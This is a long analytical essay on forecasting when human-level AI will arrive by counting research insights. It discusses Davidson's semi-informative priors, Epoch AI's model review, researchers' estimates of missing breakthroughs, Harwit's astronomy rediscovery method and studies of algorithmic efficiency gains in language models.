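Davidson thinks Laplace's rule is far too optimistic. His report for the funder Open Philanthropy notes that the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with one-month trials. He compares the reasoning to seeing a building that has stood for a month and expecting it to stand for another month. We know that most buildings last longer than that and that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

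One participant in the forum discussion was still tempted to use Laplace's rule. Davidson replied that even the best examples he could find of quick, dramatic technical progress took more than 50 years on average, and that those examples left out the many projects that failed.

The insight formula with *a* at 1 has the same flaw. A forecaster in 1957 with a list of 2 insights and a rate of 2 a year would have calculated an *E* of one year, and therefore a 91% chance of human-level AI within a decade. She could have avoided this by deciding that at least 100 insights were necessary, because the formula doesn't apply until the list is longer than that minimum.

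Davidson's solution is a "semi-informative prior". A prior is a set of probabilities that someone holds before looking at particular evidence, and his uses common sense and historical examples but no details of AI research. He chooses a probability of success for the first trial and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. His central values are 1/300 and 1, which is like imagining 299 failures before 1956. Adding the 64 real failures gives 363, so the chance of success in the next 16 years is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

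In terms of the insight formula, Davidson has replaced an *E* of 64 years with one of 363. The number of virtual successes plays the same role as *a*. When he changed it from 1 to 0.5 in Laplace's original calculation, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 20% to 11%, and the Pareto formula gives the same result when *a* falls from 1 to 0.5. A forecaster can therefore express pessimism through a large *E* or a small *a*. An *E* of 363 years with *a* at 1 gives a 10% chance of arrival within 40 years, and an *E* of 50 years with *a* at 0.167 gives 10% within 44. The medians are 363 years and about 3,100, but this difference matters little to someone planning for the next few decades.

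Davidson gives more justification for his inputs than simply choosing an exponent provides. For example, he lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to develop, which took a median of 75 years to complete. He calls arguments of this kind fairly weak and gives a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability. A comparable argument for *a* would need counts of the insights behind other technologies, made with the same significance threshold.

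He also varies what counts as a trial. With his central values, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% if trials are calendar years, 8% if each trial is a 1% increase in the total work researchers have done, and 15% if trials depend on growth in computing power. His combined central estimate is 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Changing the definition of a trial can evidently change the estimate more than switching from years to insights does in the example above, though mainly because research effort and computing power have grown so quickly.

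A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of Davidson's work, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" at AGI, let alone its probability. An insight count doesn't require a first trial, but it does require a minimum total and an exponent, which are no easier to defend.

### What the wait so far shows

AGI's absence so far can help a forecaster choose between priors. In the forum discussion, Davidson imagines someone who starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible and puts the other 80% on Laplace's rule. By 2020 that person should be 92% sure AGI is impossible and give it a 1.6% chance of arriving by 2036. With a 1/100 chance of success on the first trial instead of Laplace's 50%, they would be only 29% sure it is impossible and would give it a 6.3% chance by 2036. The less optimistic prior gives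 the higher forecast because decades of failure count much less against it.

The same reasoning applies to *a*. If the forecaster thinks a single insight might have been enough, the chance of reaching 150 insights without human-level AI is 1 in 150 when *a* is 1, and 43% when *a* is 0.167. If she began with equal trust in both values, she should now be about 98% confident in the smaller one. But if she always thought at least 100 insights were necessary, the chances are 67% and 93%, so reaching 150 is only weak evidence for the smaller value. The choice of exponent therefore depends heavily on the minimum *m*, even though *m* does not appear in the arrival formula.

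We also don't know how well past successes predict when the missing insights will be found. In one of Davidson's models for Open Philanthropy, AGI has several independent requirements, and researchers have worked on all of them since 1956. The model applies Laplace's rule to each separately. If three remain, the chance of meeting them all by 2036 is 0.8%, no matter how many others researchers have already met. If they have met 997 out of 1,000, an insight count would put the fraction found at 99.7% and, with *E* at 75 years, the wait at about three months.

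Both answers are extreme. In Davidson's model, the 997 successes are no evidence about the remaining requirements, and he presents the result as a sign of how strong the independence assumption is. The insight count assumes that the last three are no harder than the others. If people have been looking for those three insights for decades, the insights are probably harder than average, so the formula is likely to be too optimistic when the fraction found is high.

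Both approaches also give the coming year a higher chance of success than any later year. Davidson considers this a weakness, since existing systems may show that AGI is at least several years away. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

### Epoch AI's figures for the insight model

In its 2023 review of forecasting models, Epoch AI summarises the insight model as giving a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. The chance reaches 10% in 2060, and the median arrival date is after the year 3000. Epoch AI says the results are sensitive to the number of insights assumed necessary and to the parameters of the Pareto distribution, but it does not list the settings behind these figures.

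The last row of the table above comes close to reproducing Epoch AI's figures. With a 2018 start, an *E* of 50 years and an *a* of 0.167, the chance is 3.5% by 2030, 7.9% by 2050 and 15.0% by 2100. It reaches 10% in 2062, and the median is around the year 5100. These inputs are illustrative, not the model's own settings. An *E* of 75 years with an *a* of 0.22 does almost as well, giving 3%, 8% and 15% for the same years and reaching 10% in 2064. A larger *E* can be offset by a larger *a*, but *a* needs to be small in both cases.

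With *a* at 0.167, the median fraction found is 1.6%, which means more than 60 insights are missing for each one on the list. Probably few AI researchers would give that estimate if asked directly. The formula also takes about 49 million years to reach a 90% chance of arrival. A forecaster who suspects that human-level AI may never come would do better to give that possibility its own probability, as Davidson does, and then choose *a* for the cases where it does come.

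Epoch AI filled in missing dates and probabilities in its review's tables by fitting a gamma distribution to each forecast's known values, and warns that this involves subjective judgement. A gamma distribution's tail eventually shrinks much faster than a Pareto distribution's, so the two can give very different probabilities for dates far beyond the known values. At least one row of the table is also inconsistent. It lists a model based on past changes in the mode of economic production as giving an 8% chance of AGI by 2050, but a 10% chance by 2042.

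Epoch AI asked its staff to weight each model by how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. The insight model's average weight was 0.03, most of which came from two staff members who gave it 0.15 and 0.07. The economic model averaged 0.16, although the two models' forecasts up to 2050 are almost identical. The insight model's low weight therefore seems to reflect doubts about counting insights more than disagreement with the dates.

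Epoch AI averaged the models' curves using these weights and got a 54% chance of AGI by 2100. The insight model contributed less than half a percentage point to that. Averaging the figures in the table with the same weights gives 51%, which presumably differs because Epoch AI averaged the fitted curves instead. The interpolation therefore appears to have affected the result more than the insight model did.

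### How anyone could know the fraction

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson deliberately avoids claiming that researchers are some percentage of the way to AGI. He thinks such reasoning works when people can measure progress towards a known threshold, as with the number of transistors on a chip. The original version of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), notes that the Median Group's approach is closely related, but that the fraction of progress towards AGI is hard to quantify.

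Some people estimate the fraction anyway. In *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, Alan Thompson (2026) publishes a running percentage, with reasons for each change. It rose from 88% at the start of 2025 to 92% in March, 94% in July and 96% in November, then to 97% in January 2026 and 98% in July, the latest update. Thompson defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average person, including in the physical world, so his tests include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture. He made the latest increase for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot but screwed in a light bulb only 36% of the time.

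Thompson estimates progress in capabilities, which can come from more computing power or data as well as from insights. If we use his percentages as *f*, with *E* at 75 years, 88% gives a wait of about ten years and 98% gives a year and a half. At a steady rate of discovery, going from 88% to 98% would take about eight and a half years, but his countdown rose that much in about a year and a half. His percentage more likely measures something other than the fraction of insights found than a nearly sixfold increase in the rate of discovery, since most of the recent entries concern robots that handle objects better.

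His scale also has few percentage points left. He listed six separate developments between January and June 2026 at the same 97%. He had added one point for a new learning method in November 2025, and he added another for Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Another judge could easily have given either of them zero or three, and near the top of the scale such differences change the estimated wait by a factor of several.

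Thompson also quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, who said in 2025 that the fundamental concepts were already known. McGrew named transformers, large-scale pre-training, reasoning and growing multimodal capabilities (handling images and sound as well as text). He expected no new trends even by 2035. Taken literally, this puts the fraction found at 100% and the wait at zero. The formula leaves no time for engineering, though someone who believes all the ideas exist can still expect years of it before human-level AI arrives.

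A forecaster may also choose a fraction to suit a date she already has in mind. Rearranging the formula gives *f* = *E*/(*E* + wait). The judgement-based forecasts in Epoch AI's review had medians between 2039 and 2060. For a list ending in 2018 with *E* at 75 years, those dates correspond to fractions of 78% and 64%. Nobody can tell from looking at AI research whether it has produced 64% or 78% of the necessary ideas, so a forecaster who adjusts *f* until the date looks reasonable will only reproduce her prior opinion. She could guard against this by writing down her guess at *f* before calculating *E*, and by asking several other people to do the same without seeing hers.

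## Estimating how many insights are still missing

A forecaster may have an opinion about how many insights are missing without knowing what fraction researchers have found. If *k* insights are missing and researchers find *r* each year, the average wait is *k*/*r* years, and the calculation doesn't use the length of the list. AI researchers also tend to talk about the number remaining. Some say the field needs one or two more breakthroughs, but hardly any would say what percentage of the necessary ideas it already has.

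### What researchers say is missing

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks AGI needs "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" as well as scaling, and expects it in five to ten years, according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he requires AGI to have all the cognitive abilities that humans have. *Demis Hassabis AGI 框架与判断* (2026), a set of notes on two interviews from May 2026, puts his odds at 50/50 that one or two key breakthroughs are still missing. He has also allowed that "a small handful" could be missing, but fewer than five.

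Demis Hassabis's list of missing abilities has changed. In January 2025 he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. A year later, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its initial training, "has not been cracked yet". He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of the context window, the material a model can take in at once. The second list is about as long as the first, although AI systems became much better at reasoning in between.

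Others imply a number without giving one. In March 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI, and listed four open problems: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had returned to an age of research after five years of scaling. He thought that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away and that models generalise far worse than people do, which implies that at least one insight is missing.

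Some people think the number of missing insights may be zero. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed clever techniques matter little compared with computing power, data and a training objective that scales. He said even continual learning might not be a barrier. This is close to Bob McGrew's view that researchers already know the fundamental concepts. All these men except McGrew were running AI companies or laboratories when they spoke or soon afterwards, and each had reason to favour the research programme he had chosen.

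None of their lists can be converted directly into a value of *k*, because the items are abilities rather than ideas. One idea might provide both memory and continual learning, while planning might require five ideas.

AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed a broader group for its 2025 panel on the future of the field. *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, an article in The Decoder, reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, 67% of them academics, but they chose which themes to answer questions on. AAAI (2025) reports that 31% answered the questions on embodied AI (systems that act in the physical world, such as robots) and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI,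 the 76% represents between 110 and 130 people.

The result also doesn't show whether 1 or 100 insights are missing. The chapter on embodied AI comes closer, stating that researchers may already have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for an agent with human-level performance across many tasks. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when training models to reason was new, so "current approaches" meant something narrower than it would today.

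### What would justify a low number

In 2025, two LessWrong contributors, Tsvi and Abram, argued about what would justify believing that only a few ideas are still missing. Abram initially gave a 50% to 60% probability that AI would far surpass humans by about 2030. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi asked where that confidence came from.

Tsvi thinks general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that computers don't contain by default. He sees no strong evidence that researchers have most of these ideas, so he thinks forecasters should spread their probability for human-level AI over a long period. He thinks fluent language models may only show that conversation takes less general intelligence than people had assumed. He also attributes much of their recent improvement to learning from human writing, most of which developers have already used. He would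 want to see a working demonstration of the core elements of general intelligence before accepting a forecast of a few years.

Abram replied that AI companies had repeatedly found new methods when existing ones stopped producing improvements. They added training on human feedback in 2022 and training for reasoning in 2024. He also doubted that the known weaknesses of language models were fundamental. One is that models need far more text than a child hears. But in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much language as people learn from, researchers matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Tsvi was unimpressed because GPT-2 was much weaker than current models. Abram thought this was to be expected on small budgets and that a larger effort might get much better results.

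An onlooker called Mateusz argued that after enough rounds of a sceptic naming weaknesses and an optimist suggesting fixes, both should expect weaknesses that nobody has named yet. This is a problem for estimates based on a list of known gaps. Abram answered that companies don't need to foresee every problem, because they can try again whenever a method fails. That is a good reason to think they will eventually close the gaps, but it doesn't help estimate when, because every unnamed gap that needs a new idea still adds one to *k*.

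They also disagreed about whether AI tools will make ideas arrive faster. Tsvi thinks most researchers never have an idea that matters, and even a lucky one has only one, so giving people ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many. Abram objected that this was the wrong comparison, since programmers often make an ordinary algorithm 10 or 100 times faster just by working on it. He also thinks many good ideas are already in print but untested, because a professor's design for an AI system can take students 30 years to build. If AI could write the code in weeks, researchers could test and combine all of them. In that case, some of the "missing" insights would already be published, but whoever compiled the list would have overlooked them because nobody has shown yet that they work.

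Abram lowered his probability from 50% to about 30% during the exchange. He noticed that major changes in training had happened roughly once every two years, which left time for only one or two more before AI began to speed up research significantly. Human-level research ability would therefore have to come from those one or two changes, or from scaling alone before the money ran out around 2028, and he wasn't sure that either was plausible.

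Tsvi is right that a low number needs evidence, but a lack of evidence doesn't favour a high number. When a commenter suggested asking how likely it was that AGI was only two insights away, Tsvi replied that he had no idea how anyone could do that. He and Abram may not disagree much about the number. Abram accepts that general intelligence probably requires several ideas, but he expects them to be much easier to find than Tsvi does.

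### Matching the number to the rate

Suppose two insights are missing. If they are about as important as the LSTM, and insights of that importance arrive at a rate of two a year, the average wait for both is one year. If insights as important as the missing ones arrive only once a decade, the average wait is 20 years. The forecaster therefore has to measure the rate for insights as important as the ones she thinks are missing.

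The average leaves out how much the wait could vary. In a Poisson process with a rate of *r* a year, the chance of no insights in *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and the chance of exactly one is *rt* × e^(−*rt*). Both missing insights have arrived unless one of these has happened, so:

P(both within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−*rt*)(1 + *rt*)

For insights that appear once a decade, *r* is 0.1. Over ten years *rt* is 1, and the chance that both arrive is 1 − 2/e, or 26%. The median wait for both is about 17 years. There is a 10% chance that they arrive within about 5 years and a 10% chance that they take more than 39. For *k* missing insights, the bracket becomes 1 + *rt* + (*rt*)²/2 and so on, with *k* terms in all.

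| Insights missing | Average wait at one every 2 years | Chance within 10 years | Average wait at one every 10 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 99% | 10 years | 63% |
| 2 | 4 years | 96% | 20 years | 26% |
| 3 | 6 years | 88% | 30 years | 8% |
| 5 | 10 years | 56% | 50 years | 0.4% |

A forecast based on a few large insights is much less precise than one based on many small ones. If *k* insights are missing and *r* are found per year on average, the standard deviation of the wait is √*k*/*r*. For 150 missing insights found at 2 a year, the average wait is 75 years, with a standard deviation of 6. For two found at one a decade, the average is 20 years, with a standard deviation of 14, so even someone who knew both the number and the rate could not say much about the date.

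Hassabis's estimate of one or two transformer-level breakthroughs in five to ten years implies a rate of between 0.1 and 0.4 a year. The coarsest version of the path from recurrent networks to language models had three entries in 38 years, or about 0.08 a year. At that rate, there is a 55% chance of at least one more within ten years and a 19% chance of at least two. His estimate could still be right, because three events are too few to rule out a rate almost three times as high, and far more people now work on AI than in the 1990s.

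Abram's rate is based on even less data. Two changes of training method in four years average one every two years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 16 years to nearly two a year. The chance of two more within five years could therefore be anywhere from about 4% to nearly 100%. People can usually identify big breakthroughs more confidently than small ones, but the big ones are too few for anyone to estimate their rate well.

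The forecaster also has to decide how much probability to give to zero. Suppose she takes Hassabis's 50/50 to mean a half chance that nothing is missing, and divides the rest equally between one breakthrough and two. At one a decade, the chance that researchers will have every necessary idea within ten years is 72%. Of that, 50 percentage points come from the possibility that they have them already. (She could also spread her belief over many more values of *k*, as the Pareto version does with the total.)

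### In parallel or in sequence

The formula assumes that the field finds missing insights at the same rate whether five are left or one. This assumption is reasonable if each insight depends on the one before it, or if researchers who finish one problem all move on to the next.

The wait is shorter if a separate team can work on each problem from the start. If two problems each take a team ten years on average, each team has a 63% chance of finishing within ten years. The chance that both do is 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%, compared with 26% if the second team can't begin until the first has finished. Working in parallel cuts the average wait from 20 years to 15. For *k* problems, the average wait is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) years, so five problems take 23 years instead of 50.

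A rate taken from history already includes the work of many teams. If the entire field produces one large insight a decade, giving each missing insight its own rate of one a decade assumes that research speeds up. The forecaster should also allow for large insights that aren't among the missing ones. If only half are missing ones, the useful rate is one every 20 years, and the average wait for two missing insights is 40 years.

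Some insights in AI have depended on earlier ones, while others have arrived independently. The transformer was built on attention, which researchers had developed three years earlier, and researchers needed capable language models before they could train them to reason at length. Dropout and attention came from separate lines of work, and neither depended on the other. Laboratories are now working on memory, continual learning and planning at the same time. Nobody knows whether they can solve one without the others, so it makes sense to calculate the wait both for insights that must come in sequence and for insights that can be found in parallel.

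### Harwit's estimate for astronomy

All these values of *k* come from people's impressions. In his 1981 book *Cosmic Discovery*, reissued as Harwit (2019), the astronomer Martin Harwit tried instead to estimate from data how many kinds of cosmic phenomena remained to be found. His list had 43 major phenomena, including stars, planets, galaxies and unidentified radio sources, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Are there many more astronomical discoveries out there?*.

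Harwit used the fact that astronomers sometimes discover the same phenomenon twice with quite different instruments, such as an optical telescope and an X-ray detector. Astronomy (2005) explains that he compared this to collecting baseball cards. Someone who buys cards at random gets few duplicates at first and more as the collection nears completion, so the duplicates suggest how large the full set is.

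In its simplest form the calculation is short. Suppose there are *N* phenomena and astronomers have independently found each one *m* times on average. If the finds are random, about *N*e^(−*m*) phenomena have not been found at all, *Nm*e^(−*m*) have been found once and *Nm*²e^(−*m*)/2 twice. Squaring the second quantity and dividing by twice the third gives the first:

number still unseen ≈ (number found once)² ÷ (2 × number found twice)

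The estimate depends heavily on a handful of rediscoveries. For example, suppose astronomers had found 35 of the 43 phenomena once, 7 twice and 1 three times. The formula would give 35² ÷ 14, or about 88 unseen phenomena, so they would have found about a third of the total. If they had instead found 41 once and 2 twice, it would give about 420 unseen, and they would have found only 9%.

Harwit's real results have a similar range. In a 1986 paper in *Nature*, he and Roger Hildebrand first checked that the list was a reasonable sample, then estimated that astronomers had found between a tenth and a third of all discoverable phenomena. Later accounts of his conclusions differ. *The Exploration of the Unknown* gives 30% to 40%, and says he also estimated how much of the range of possible observations astronomers had covered. *Astronomy* gives a third to a half, and *The Case Against Cosmology*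 gives no more than 10%. Some of the variation may come from different versions of the estimate.

Astronomers still disagree about how many kinds of phenomena remain undiscovered. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* considers it plausible that few remain, because telescopes have now covered the whole sky at all wavelengths. *Searches for Rare and New Types of Objects* argues that astronomers have sampled much of the possible range of observations poorly, and sees great potential in watching how the sky changes over time. Fast radio bursts, which last a few thousandths of a second and were first reported in 2007, are an example of what such searches can find, but one new phenomenon is compatible with any of the estimates.

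### Why the method doesn't transfer to AI

Harwit and Hildebrand had a good argument that the stock of astronomical phenomena is finite. The age of the universe limits how far astronomers can see, and there are only so many kinds of radiation they can observe. They compared the search to exploring the Earth, which has a limited number of major rivers and mountains. AI ideas have no such limit, because researchers can keep combining old ones into new ones. The number of ideas also depends on how finely they are divided. Even if the stock were finite, several different sets of ideas might each be enough for human-level AI.

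The method also requires independent searches. An X-ray detector detects a source whether or not optical astronomers have catalogued it. AI researchers, by contrast, read the same papers, so once someone has published an idea, nobody else has a reason to discover it. Clancy describes a study of new scientific keywords in which 197, or 5.6%, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. He thinks that is probably too high and uses 2–3%. If 3 of every 100 ideas had two discoverers and the rest had one, Harwit's reasoning would put the fraction found at 6%. But duplicates may be rare because researchers read each other's work, in which case 6% is far too low.

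The formula could also underestimate how many ideas are left, because duplicate discoveries lower its estimate. Researchers who start from the same papers tend to see the same next step, so several of them find the obvious ideas while all of them miss the difficult ones.

Rediscoveries also cannot reveal anything that present tools cannot reach. Harwit found that major astronomical discoveries tend to follow major advances in instruments. A phenomenon that no existing telescope can detect adds nothing to the singles or the duplicates. The same is true of an AI idea that nobody can test until computers are a thousand times faster.

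Secrecy at AI companies could produce better data. Two companies that privately developed the same technique would be closer to Harwit's independent instruments than two published papers are. But employees move between companies, and competitors learn where to look from news of a result. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that training a model to reason at length worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method. Even a full record from inside the companies would count every idea within their reach, including the many that human-level AI doesn't need.

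## Weighting insights by how much they improved AI systems

An insight count gives the transformer the same weight as a technique that only just meets the Median Group's threshold of matching the LSTM. Few people think these advances are equally important. Equal weights can still give a reasonable forecast if large and small insights appear in similar proportions throughout the record, because the count then grows in proportion to the total improvement. But if a few insights account for most of the improvement, the forecast should depend mainly on when those few arrived, which an unweighted count doesn't reflect.

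### A few large steps or many small ones

The economist Robin Hanson calls this the question of how "lumpy" progress is. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, contrasts a few big improvements with a slow and steady trickle. Hanson expects the trickle, and in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* he cites a large literature on innovation that finds most of the value in many small advances. He says computer science has so far followed the same pattern. He also thinks human-level AI is at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning, according to the notes in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

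Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has long disagreed with Hanson. He offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence of lumpiness, because it outplayed earlier programs without any human knowledge of Go. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often big ones happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky asked what, short of the world ending, would change Hanson's mind.

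Hanson responded by proposing a test based on citations. In most disciplines, the distribution of citations is nearly the same once each paper's total is divided by the average for its field and year. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson predicted that they would not, but he gave no figures for machine learning. He thought it unlikely that citations depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, but he acknowledged that the test would fail if they did, because every field would then show the same distribution however lumpy its progress.

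If Hanson's prediction is right, AI is about as lumpy as other research, but both may be very lumpy. The citation curve that fields share is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of papers' citation counts form a bell curve. If the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.1, the most-cited tenth of papers gets 43% of the citations and the least-cited half gets 14%.

Both men's views suggest problems with a plain count. If Yudkowsky is right, a few entries should have far more weight than the rest. If Hanson is right, most progress comes from advances too small to be on the list. For example, fifty improvements of 10% each multiply to a 117-fold gain, even though each would be a much smaller advance than the LSTM.

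Some direct evidence supports the view that progress comes from many small insights. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 study in which Katja Grace compared the contributions of algorithms and hardware to progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly through incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace considered her estimates optimistic, partly because people notice the problems that are progressing fast.

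### Measuring size by the computation saved

The usual measure of an advance is its gain in algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. An advance that halves the computation has a gain of 2. Successive gains multiply, so the forecaster adds their logarithms. Base 2 is convenient because it expresses each gain as a number of doublings.

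| Gain | Doublings | Share of the count | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 20% | 3% |
| 1.3 | 0.38 | 20% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 20% | 7% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 20% | 12% |
| 60 | 5.91 | 20% | 73% |
| All five: 281 | 8.13 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose these five insights arrived at five-year intervals, so the list covers 25 years. The plain count grows by 0.2 a year, which gives a count-to-rate ratio of 25 years. A forecaster who thinks half the insights are still missing would expect to wait another 25 years.

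When insights are weighted, the forecast wait depends on the order in which they arrived. If they arrived in the order of the table, the last decade produced the gains of 2 and 60, which together make 6.9 doublings. At that rate, researchers would need 12 years to repeat all 8.13 doublings. If the gain of 60 came first and the others followed in order, the last decade produced 1.6 doublings, and the same calculation gives 51 years.

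Weighting also shows how little evidence these five insights provide. When insights arrive at random, the uncertainty in a weighted rate depends on the sum of the squared weights divided by the square of their sum. The weighted rate for these five is as uncertain as a rate based on fewer than two equally weighted insights. The rate is much less uncertain for a long list with less unequal weights. If the largest tenth of 150 insights account for a third of the logarithmic gain, as they would under an exponential distribution, weighting raises the margin of error on the rate only from 8% to 12%. Equal weights are acceptable for such a list, as long as the typical size of an insight has not changed over time.

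### What happens when researchers retrain the old designs

The table's gain of 60 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers is a real estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), and that growth in computing power had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

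Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which advances produced the gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team put that gain at 22,000-fold, which corresponds to a little under ten years of halving the computation needed every 8 months (eleven full years would give about 93,000-fold). They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and retrained the model. For each change, they compared how much computation the two versions needed to reach the same prediction error.

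| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's calculation | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each adjustment during training | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary signals for word position | The original transformer's signals | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU activation function, which shapes each unit's output | The GeLU function | 1.17 |
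| A simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the adjustments | The original schedule | Under 1.05 |

These gains are small. Switching from an LSTM to an early transformer gave a larger gain, but only 4.7-fold at this scale, far below 60-fold. Even after adding published estimates for advances they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

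They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an LSTM at the error level the smallest models could reach, and 26 times as efficient at a lower error level that took more computation to reach.

This is because the two designs improve at different rates. In the fitted curves, the part of the error that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.093) for the transformer and *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where *C* is the computation used in training. To match a transformer trained with *C*, an LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or *C*^1.39. Dividing by *C* gives an efficiency gap proportional to *C*^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies the gap by about 2.4. The slope hardly changed when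 Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements made since 2017. Replacing AdamW with plain gradient descent also made little difference to the slope.

They found one other advance that matters more at large scales, the move to compute-optimal training. They calculated its effect from published formulas, without new experiments. The gain is less than tenfold for most of the range of computation that developers have used, but grows quickly for the largest models.

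Finally, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results along the growth of the largest training runs. From 2017 to 2025, the total gain over an LSTM was about 21,400-fold. The switch to early transformers contributed a factor of 846 and compute-optimal training a factor of almost 10, together 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, they reconstructed a 6,930-fold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold. This explains 88% of the estimated gain on a logarithmic scale and leaves a factor of about 3.2 unexplained. They suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces or many small advances could account for the rest.

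Most of that reconstruction depends on the extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, while the conclusions extend to about 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters, starting from a lower total of 3,360-fold. They changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the curve fixed at a point within their experiments, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they didn't. The two scale-dependent advances accounted for most of the gain in every version, so that finding is much more robust than the total. But they warn that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

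One advance accounts for most of the gain, which seems to support Yudkowsky's view. But the 2017 transformer paper combined several ideas, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't measure all of them separately. Counting these ideas as one may explain part of the advance's large share. The results also weaken the argument that smooth progress implies many small ideas. If an idea improves efficiency more as training runs grow, and training runs grow steadily, a single discovery will produce steady efficiency gains for years.

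### An insight without a fixed weight

A compiler weighting the transformer by these results would first have to choose a training scale. The switch from an LSTM to an early transformer is worth 2.2 doublings in the small experiments and 9.7 in the extrapolation to 2025. Its weight would therefore grow by 7.5 doublings just because developers trained larger models, without any new discovery. A weighted cumulative count could keep rising even after AI research had stopped producing insights.

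The choice of baseline matters as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when they are compared with ordinary transformers. The 63% growth rate would also drop to zero if training runs stopped getting larger.

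For a forecast, the better baseline is the best design already in use, because it shows what the next advance adds to current systems. The comparison should use the largest scale that developers can afford at the time. Small experiments can be misleading about results at that scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorted advances by whether they depend on large amounts of computing power, then tested examples on a small model. The compute-dependent advances didn't help the small model, and some made it slightly worse, although they tended to be the most important advances overall. The other advances improved performance at every scale tested.

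### Estimates of the yearly gain

A forecaster could use an estimate of how much total efficiency improves each year instead of weighting individual insights. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three such estimates seemed to agree. The 8-month halving time found by Ho and colleagues corresponds to about a 3-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei guessed about 4-fold in 2025, and a separate analysis of prices by Gundlach and co-authors gave about 3-fold.

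Other recent estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line to the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training computation. In the median line, the computation needed falls 16-fold a year, while an average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the paper forecasts about 20-fold in the next year.

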